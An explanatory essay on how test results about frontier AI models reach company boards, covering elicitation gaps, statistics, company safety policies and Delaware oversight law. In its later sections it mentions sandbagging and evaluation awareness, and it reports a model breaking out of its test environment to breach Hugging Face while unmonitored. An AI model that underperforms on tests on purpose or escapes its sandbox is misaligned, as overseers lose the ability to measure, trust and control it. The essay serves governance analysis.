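# Can the boards of AI companies get an accurate picture of what their models can do?

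## How information about a model reaches the board

A board of directors answers for a company as a whole. The boards of companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), oversee an unusual kind of product, because nobody can tell in advance what it will be able to do. A model's abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data. Engineers do not write in each ability, so staff have to test the model to discover them. Some abilities are useful and some are dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Directors do not run the tests, so they rely on what staff found and executives passed on when they oversee decisions about a model.

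### Directors, executives and safety staff

A board sets the company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. Most of its members usually have other jobs. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that non-executive directors work part-time and so rely on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

A board committee is a small group of directors that handles one subject for the full board. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and describes it as the body that oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Its directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Anthropic gives part of this work to a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and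 remove some directors. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly.

The chief executive runs the company day to day and decides whether to release a model. The safety staff, who design the tests and safeguards, work for the chief executive, so the people who know most about a model report to the person whose decisions the board is meant to check. Schuett treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives have the information. According to reporting that Schuett cites with caution, members of OpenAI's board felt in 2023 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information from them.

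### One test result on its way up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, gives a detailed public account of how test results reach the board. That process may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the policy, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI companies keep their board papers private, so any account of what information is lost at each step relies partly on inference from the rules and from the incentives of the people involved.

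In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a small practice computer network. Its testers let the model try 50 times, and it gets in 10 times.

A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do. It gives little information about how the model will behave in use. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through instructions, tools, extra training, repeated attempts and time. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. A model in a poor harness will score lower than it could.

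A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, just as a high jumper who clears 1.50 metres may also be able to clear 1.60. OpenAI's policy is to treat any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", even though its testers are supposed to use the highest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests.

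Luck also affects the count. A basketball player who makes 10 of 50 free throws may really be a somewhat better or worse shot than 20%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with a measured result. For a player or a model that succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

In the invented case, the testers know several things that a reader who sees only the 20% score does not. They allowed one hour for each attempt. The harness crashed in eight of the 50 attempts, and they counted those as failures; without them, the score would be 10 out of 42, or 24%. One afternoon a colleague tried a better harness, and the model got in on three of five attempts.

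The **safety team** gathers the scores from all the automated tests into a Capabilities Report, together with any noteworthy observations that bear on how to read them. Somebody has to judge what is noteworthy. Three successes in five tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, so a careful writer has a respectable reason to leave the afternoon out. Schuett gives a less respectable one. The people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it, and since they want to release it quickly they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. (Some companies, he notes, also have a separate team test the model before release.)

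The report goes to an **internal advisory group**. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The chief executive or a delegate appoints them for one-year terms. The group's main task is to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a safety policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and describes them in words. For example, a model is at the High level for cybersecurity if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without help. For the automated tests, OpenAI also sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Suppose this score is 30% in the invented case.

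The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organisation. A conclusion reduces the score to a yes or a no, so a score of 20%, with an interval that reaches past the 30% line, becomes "not crossed". Members may disagree, but the chair makes the final decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, so the record may include doubts that the recommendation leaves out.

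The chief executive, or someone they name, receives the recommendation with its rationale, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group. Information about how close the decision was tends to get lost at this point, because a decision to release settles the question for everyone who has to carry it out. Schuett worries that executives then tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

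The board's committee has what OpenAI calls "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, but it has to know what to ask for. A director who has never heard about an afternoon test with a better harness has no particular reason to request the notes from it.

The full board is the most powerful body in the chain because it can reverse a decision or order a different course. But it is also the furthest from the test, and OpenAI's rules on decision-making do not prescribe a set report from the committee to the other directors. In the invented case, the board is told only that the model is below the High level for cyberattacks. Nobody has lied, and most of the omissions were reasonable individually, since directors cannot read the logs of 50 attempts and a summary has to leave something out. But the board never hears about the crashes, the time limit or the better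 harness, all of which suggested that the model was stronger.

### Why an underestimate costs a board more than random error

Random error pushes a score up as often as down, and running more attempts reduces it. If the testers had run 200 attempts and counted 40 successes, the interval would have narrowed to between about 15% and 26%. Weak elicitation pushes a score down, and more attempts don't correct this. Suppose a good harness would lift the model to 45%. Another 150 attempts with the poor harness would then give the directors a narrower interval around the wrong number, entirely below the 30% line. A confidence interval accounts for random error but not for the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with more effort or better methods.

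Tests can also overstate what a model can do, for instance when a practice network is easier to break into than a real one. Under OpenAI's policy, a model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High level, and during development if it reaches the Critical level. A score above the threshold leads the advisory group to investigate further, and a deep dive may then expose a false alarm. But if a test underestimates the model and the score falls below the threshold, the group can recommend no further action, which ends the inquiry.

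Other checks depend on the same score. OpenAI plans to bring in outside evaluators when it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and it gives the Capabilities Report as an example of a basis for that judgement. It also exempts most models made by further training or compressing a model already found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. An underestimate can therefore prevent the checks that would have revealed it, and can carry over to models derived from the original.

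Overestimating a model's abilities delays products and leads to safeguards that use up computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Even so, OpenAI has chosen to lean towards caution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence.

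That precaution is sound, but it depends on information from staff lower in the company. The same framework allows some evaluations to help show that a model has not reached a threshold, and a test with weak elicitation shows very little. Whoever applies the precaution has to know how weak the test was, but the test conditions, failed attempts and doubts that would reveal this tend to drop out of reports on their way up to the board.

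In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had earlier assessed that it might. OpenAI revised its assessment after further evidence and additional evaluations, and the new one required stronger safeguards. Had the company stopped at its first round of tests, its directors would have overseen the same model on the basis of the earlier, less serious assessment.

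### Three ways the picture falls behind the model

The board's picture can be out of date or incomplete because testing missed some of what the model can do, because staff were already using the model inside the company, or because an ability surfaced after release. A right to see documents helps to a different degree in each case.

Tests can miss a model's abilities, so a board can be misinformed even if nobody withholds anything. The company may never have tested for the ability in question, or may have tested for it under conditions unlike those in which people later use the model. Schuett adds that most tests examine only how a model behaves, not why. Such tests would mislead if a model did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be harder to catch if the model recognized that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In these cases, even directors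 who saw every company document would be falsely reassured, believing that the model lacks an ability because a test did not find it.

AI companies differ in what they promise about testing and oversight. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of 12 developers. All 12 contain some commitment to accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders. Nine define capability thresholds. Only seven contain a commitment to bring out a model's full ability during evaluations. At the other five (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA), the overseers have no published assurance that evaluators tried to do so. Any of these companies may do better or worse in practice than its policy promises.

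**Internal deployment** is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before or without public release. Employees see every day what the model can do, so the information usually exists, but companies mostly write formal reports around a release. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it applies to systems that stay inside the company mainly when they act with some independence and represent a substantial advance. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers those used internally only in some cases.

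OpenAI has since tightened its practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. The board's role remains loosely defined, because the outcomes of these reviews "may be" discussed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A director who wants to know which models staff are using now would do better to ask than to wait for a report.

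An **ability that surfaces after release** may be new to the company as well as the board. Schuett argues that nobody can test for every relevant ability, so people discover some of them long after release. Users also add to what a model can do by training it further on specialised material or connecting it to new tools. A report that was accurate when the board's committee saw it at release may be out of date a few months later.

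OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update the risk report on each of its most capable models. For models subject to European law, it will update the report sooner if it has reason to think that the grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. The company can learn whether abilities have changed only by testing again, and under its framework lighter tests between full assessments are at its discretion. Material changes to the framework go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the framework does not require the same for updated model reports, so the directors may not learn that the description they relied on has changed.

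## What boards are entitled to be told

What directors or a committee may see, ask for or commission depends partly on company policy and partly on law. The policies deal directly with AI models, but executives propose them and the company can change them quickly. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Company law changes more slowly and gives directors strong rights against their executives, but it was not written with AI models in mind.

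### What the companies promise

Anthropic's main document for decisions about its models is the Risk Report, in which staff set out what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, specialists draft the report and other staff comment on any weak methods or missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they "promptly" send the board their decision, the report and the internal comments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the same material.

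The internal comments may be the most useful part of the package. In the invented case, if the colleague who tried a better harness had reported the result in a comment on a Risk Report, the directors should have received it. The two executives also see any early feedback from outside experts, but Anthropic does not list that feedback among what it sends the board.

The order of events changes when the company's case rests on a comparison with its rivals. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The rule puts a check on an argument that could otherwise excuse almost any release. However, Anthropic gives the job of interpreting the policy to the Responsible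 Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision would need approval and who therefore has a large say in whether the comparison played a "major role".

Anthropic's board also receives a quarterly update on all staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. Staff can make these reports anonymously. The company must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These reports depend on an employee recognising that something broke the rules, so they are more likely to reveal that a test was skipped than that it was weak.

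The trust receives regular briefings and can also request an external review of a Risk Report. It can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

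These powers may be less secure than they look. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI involves its directors earlier. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it promised that company leadership would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee and the full board can together delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, and the full board gets periodic briefings. For o1, released the same month as the update, the committee reviewed both the test results and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch, so its members did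 not have to take those criteria on trust.

An early briefing matters because a decision is easier to change before release. Anthropic's directors could object to a decision they learned about later, and a board can legally overrule its executives. But by then customers may already be using the model, and nobody can undo what they have done with it.

OpenAI's arrangement has gaps too. The company did not define a "major" release, and the executives who give the briefing are the ones who want to launch. The promise of regular contact with safety and security staff helps, since the committee can then get information without going through those executives. The full board's power under the *Preparedness Framework* to order a different course seems broad enough to include more testing, but OpenAI gives the explicit power to ask for a deep dive to the Safety Advisory Group.

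Google, Meta and xAI promised their directors much less in the safety policies they published in 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigned internal councils to review its response to a worrying test result. Meta let a leadership team choose between release, further testing and stronger safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to name a member of staff as "risk owner" for each area of danger. None of the three policies provided for regular reports to the board on what a model can do. The directors may well receive private briefings, but outsiders cannot check this.

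| Company | Who decides | What the board receives | When | Power to delay or commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, the Risk Report and staff comments | Promptly after the decision | Board approval not required; the trust can request an external review |
| Anthropic, case resting on rivals | The same two, with the approval of the board and the trust | The Risk Report, for approval | Before the company goes ahead | Board or trust can refuse approval |
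| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A briefing on safety tests for major releases, and other reports on request | In time to delay a release | Committee and board can delay a release; board can reverse a decision |
| Google (2025 policy) | Internal councils review the response | No regular report promised | Not stated | None stated |
| Meta (2025 policy) | A leadership team | No regular report promised | Not stated | None stated |
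| xAI (2025 policy) | Risk owners manage each area | No regular report promised | Not stated | None stated |

Independent reviewers have found the policies weak overall. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found among the 12 would score only 52%. One criterion is whether a company has a system for collecting risk information and reporting it to senior management and the board. The scores measure what companies have published, so a company with good private reporting and a thin policy would score badly.

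The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord describes four layers of control, including internal controls, an outside auditor and, as the fourth layer, an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, so the accord could change more at a company whose published policy gave the board no role. Even there, a new committee will learn only what others report to it or what it has the power to find out.

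### What the law adds

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware law governs the directors' duties whatever the companies' safety policies contain.

The most direct right to information is in section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court described a director's access to information as "essentially unfettered", with narrow exceptions such as legal advice on a dispute between the director and the company.

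On the traditional broad reading of this right, an Anthropic director would not have to wait for a Risk Report and could ask for the test logs, the list of crashed attempts and the notes from the afternoon with the better harness. But the director has to know or suspect that such notes exist. The right covers only records, so a single director cannot use it to make the company run a test. A director who takes the company to court has probably lost the cooperation of the people who could explain the logs.

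Delaware judges have also developed a duty for directors to set up a reporting system, so that information reaches the board without anyone having to ask. The duty dates from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court thought directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. They must have known that they were not doing their job, so bad luck or ordinary carelessness is not enough.

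For two decades shareholders rarely won anything with this argument, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and management had no set process for telling directors about it. Managers had received a series of worrying reports in the years before the deaths, but the board had heard only some favourable news about food safety and none of those reports. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulations and that managers talked to the board about operations, but the court held that this did not amount to a board-level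 system for monitoring food safety.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that management reported on safety only when it chose to. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. In both cases the judges were deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, so they took the shareholders' allegations as true.

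By analogy, dangerous abilities look mission critical for a company whose main product is a powerful AI model. One reason for doubt is that the duty of oversight grew out of breaches of law, and judges have been reluctant to extend it to bad business judgements. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors responsible for missing the risks of subprime mortgages. This doubt is now weaker for AI companies because laws back documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a company that fails to follow its own testing procedures may be breaking the law. It is still unclear how a Delaware court would treat a failure to detect a dangerous ability.

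The second doubt matters more for the accuracy of a board's picture. The duty requires a good-faith attempt at a reporting system, and courts do not ask whether the reports were accurate. A board that discussed dangerous abilities every quarter using results from tests with a poor harness would be wrong each time, but it would very probably still meet the standard.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence. Without this rule few people would agree to join a board, since no director can check everything personally.

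The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found that he knew too little about the deal for his talk to count as a report. It held that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

*In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) is closer to the problem of AI testing. Clovis was developing a cancer drug, and its trial's rules allowed it to count only patients whose improvement a later scan had confirmed. Its managers were also counting unconfirmed cases, which made the drug look more effective. According to the complaint, the directors understood the rule and saw signs that managers were breaking it. The Court of Chancery let the claim go forward. The directors could not simply accept the number they received, because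 they knew how it should have been produced. An AI company's director who is told only that a model is "below the High level" has no comparable reason for suspicion, and the law will normally protect that director even if the model proves far more capable.

European rules deal with AI more directly, but they focus on who is responsible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to make a supervisory body, such as a board or one of its committees, or another independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks. They must also arrange internal and, where appropriate, external assurance for that body that risks are being handled adequately. Management bodies must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, computing power and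 access to information. The code does not prescribe what a regular report to directors must contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

OpenAI has given the European duty to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Material changes to the framework also go to them. The framework does not specify whether the Irish directors receive the same briefings on test results before a major release, although they would need them to carry out the duty properly.

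### Knowledge that someone withholds and knowledge that nobody has

Most of these rights are based on the assumption that someone in the company knows the truth and the board's problem is getting it, which is sometimes correct. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that the reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. If the board was right, it lacked information that its chief executive had, and stronger rights to documents and to direct contact with staff would have helped. But such rights are useful only to the extent that directors can act on what they learn. Altman was back within four days, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

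In a less dramatic case, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, which counts the best of a model's several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had led to a substantial underestimate, and it had recorded the weaknesses in an internal Capability Report. A director could have learned how far to trust the scores by reading the full report, but not by hearing only the conclusion, so a right to see the report would have been enough in this case.

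In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out of its test environment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. A director who had demanded every document about the model beforehand would have found a low estimate of its abilities and no monitoring records to contradict it. Because of the underestimate, OpenAI lacked one of the main sources of evidence that could have corrected it. A director might still have asked which models the company was not monitoring, and why. The answer would have revealed the decision not to monitor this one, but not what it could do.

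A company may also know that it is unsure what its model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. With a right to information, directors can learn of this doubt and judge how far to rely on the company's conclusion, but they still can't learn from it whether the model had in fact crossed the threshold.

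Finding out what nobody knows requires new work. In the invented case, suppose the model's true success rate is 20% with the old harness and 45% with a better one. If the board orders another 50 attempts, the score will reach the 30% line only about 6% of the time with the old harness, but about 99% of the time with the better one. The right to commission work is therefore of little use to directors unless they can ask for a different method or a different team, rather than only a repeat of the same test.

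Few of the formal rights include the power to order new tests. The external review that Anthropic's trust can request examines whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and it may recommend ways to reduce risk. A good reviewer will notice a missing test, but Anthropic does not list running tests among the things the review must cover. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for new tests, but it answers to the chief executive. A full board can order whatever work it likes, and this may be its most valuable power if it has time to use it. Work commissioned after a release will tell the board more about a model that is already in use, so the power to delay a release at OpenAI matters even to a director who never intends to block one.

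A second round of testing commissioned by the board will also miss an ability if the testers do not know how to build a harness good enough to reveal it, or never think to look for it. Directors can reduce this risk by paying for more varied tests, but they cannot be sure that the tests have found everything.

### The case against stronger rights

One objection is that boards would be overloaded, since one round of tests on one model can produce thousands of pages of logs. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it moved away from specifying its evaluations in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to practically approve them beforehand. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, because the change gives it more freedom. But the problem is real, because a board that had to approve every new test would either slow the testers down or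 approve tests without understanding them.

Wider access also makes leaks more likely. A detailed report on how a model carries out a cyberattack could help an attacker, and it may contain trade secrets, which is a concern because some directors also run other companies. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted version of its Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the material was too sensitive for a growing company. The risk of leaks is a good reason to have directors read the most sensitive material in a secure room, or to limit it to a committee, but a weak reason to keep it from the board entirely, since a company that trusts 200 employees with a report can presumably trust four directors.

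A more serious worry is that strong rights blur responsibility. At present one person, or two at Anthropic, answers for the decision to release a model. If the board approved every release, a chief executive could point to that approval when something went wrong, and the directors would have to judge a decision they had shared. As a compromise, Anthropic requires the board's approval only when the company's case rests heavily on comparison with its rivals, while OpenAI leaves the decision to the chief executive but lets the directors delay or reverse it.

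A cautious lawyer could advise a board to ask for less information, because directors can rely on the report in front of them if they never hear that a test was weak, but may be ignoring a warning if they hear about it and do nothing. The duty to maintain a reporting system gives boards a reason to ask for more, but it requires only that the system be reasonable.

Finally, most directors could not use the raw data if they had it. Reading a log of a failed attack and judging whether the model nearly succeeded takes expertise. Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI named as chair of its committee in 2024, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and could do it, but few boards have such a member. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Most directors cannot audit financial accounts either, so boards have a small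 committee that hires its own expert.

These objections count heavily against sending every director everything, but much less against a small committee that can talk to the testers without executives present, take its own technical advice and order a limited amount of new work before a release. The main drawback of that arrangement is delay, which competing companies dislike. OpenAI nevertheless accepted a pause of about two weeks in part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin. In the invented case, 50 more one-hour attempts would take about two days if the testers ran them one after another, and much less if they ran them side by side.

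## Judging whether tests brought out what a model can do

If a committee can order new tests before a release, which ones it should order depends on why the first score might be too low. A director can learn the main reasons without being an engineer.

Success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network without cheating has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have misread its instructions, run out of time, hit a fault in the test or refused to take part, and it scores zero in every case. Testers therefore treat a score as a lower bound. How far the model's ability might exceed its score depends on how many of these other explanations they have ruled out.

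### What 30 failures can rule out

Suppose the invented company sets its model a harder test, against a practice network with active defences, and the model fails all 30 attempts. By the time the result reaches the directors, it reads "the model cannot do this".

That claim is too strong, because the model could have failed all 30 attempts by chance. If its true success rate were 10%, the probability of 30 failures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the rate were 5%, the probability would be about 21%.

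| True success rate | Chance of 30 failures in 30 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 74% | 63% |

Statisticians commonly reject a possible success rate if it would produce a result this extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 30 failures in 30 attempts rule out success rates above about 9.5%, but no lower rates. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same limit, here 10%.

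The last column is closer to an attacker's position than the middle one, because someone with a capable model can easily make many attempts and may need only one success. The comparison is imperfect, because a failed attack can alert the defenders and 100 attempts on one target are not fully independent. Still, a model with a 5% success rate could seem incapable in a small test and be a serious threat in real use.

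To lower the limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. That is affordable when attempts last an hour and run side by side, but very expensive when each one takes days.

The 30 also have to be real attempts. If somebody finds in the logs that the harness crashed in six and the model refused in four, only 20 remain, and the limit rises to about 14%. These calculations don't correct for a poor harness.

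### Instructions, tools and memory

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Testers can write instructions that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, or let several copies criticise each other's work. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training would.

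METR (2024) had earlier suggested that testers should, at a minimum, give the model some extra training in following instructions and using tools, and the best harness available, with step-by-step reasoning and a command line. METR presented this as informed guesswork, since it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests still lacked basic techniques of this kind.

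Clumsy instructions alone can lower a model's score. A model may receive instructions from the test, the harness and the model's developer, and these can conflict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an instruction about when to decline a question clashed with the harness's own instructions and reduced accuracy. The paper also reports that adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%.

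Harnesses can make a much bigger difference than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two sets of results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness used OpenAI's own method of managing memory, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. With it, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

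Those two figures come from different reasoning settings, but the setting explains little of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness.

OpenAI had come across the same effect in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the test, which puzzled staff because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the logs showed the harness deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When staff turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,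 and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra then showed a large gap too, which makes the explanation much easier to believe.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it shows how models compare under identical conditions. But a board worried about a dangerous ability needs to know what a skilled user could get out of the model, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Reports mislead when they mix the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including the outlet's own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from OpenAI's harness and the second from the standard one. With the standard harness for both, the figures would have been 62.7% and 7.8%. A summary for directors could easily contain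 the same mistake, in either direction.

Puzzle games are very different from cyberattacks, and there is no good reason to expect a gap of the same size on other tasks. The games reward memory over many moves, which the standard harness restricted. But a long attack on a computer network also depends on remembering what has already failed.

### Budget and repeated attempts

Most tests limit how much work a model may do, usually by capping its spending in dollars or its use of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. For years the limit hardly mattered, because models got stuck early and a larger budget only made the test more expensive.

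In March 2026 AISI reported that this had changed for cybersecurity. Working with Irregular, an AI security company, it found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow, succeeding more often and solving some tasks for the first time. In July AISI published results from larger runs in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and concluded that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate ability.

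Part of the reason is that models need far more tokens for longer tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, models need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to include the attacks of most concern in a safety policy. The same limit may be generous for short tasks, so it can look adequate on average even when the test provides almost no information about the model's ability on the hardest tasks.

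*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test made up of 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the problems, while the four other models Epoch tried, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

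Epoch AI then continued testing Astra with larger budgets, varied set-ups and repeated attempts. Astra solved five problems in total. It solved the original two every time, in six of six attempts on one and four of four on the other. It solved the three new ones in two of four, one of three and one of three attempts. Each success on the new problems cost more than $300, the cheapest $363, so the official run could not have solved them the same way. Even with no spending limit, a single attempt at a problem with a one-in-three success rate would fail two times out of three.

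All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch still gives Astra's score as 3%, because the later attempts followed no fixed protocol and mixed several changes at once. The results also leave open whether Astra can solve the other 63 problems. It failed on those in 172 attempts, fewer than three per problem on average, and even three failures in a row on a problem are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%.

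Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI released proofs for many of these, but it produced them with an unreleased model other than Astra, so they don't show how much of Astra's ability Epoch missed.

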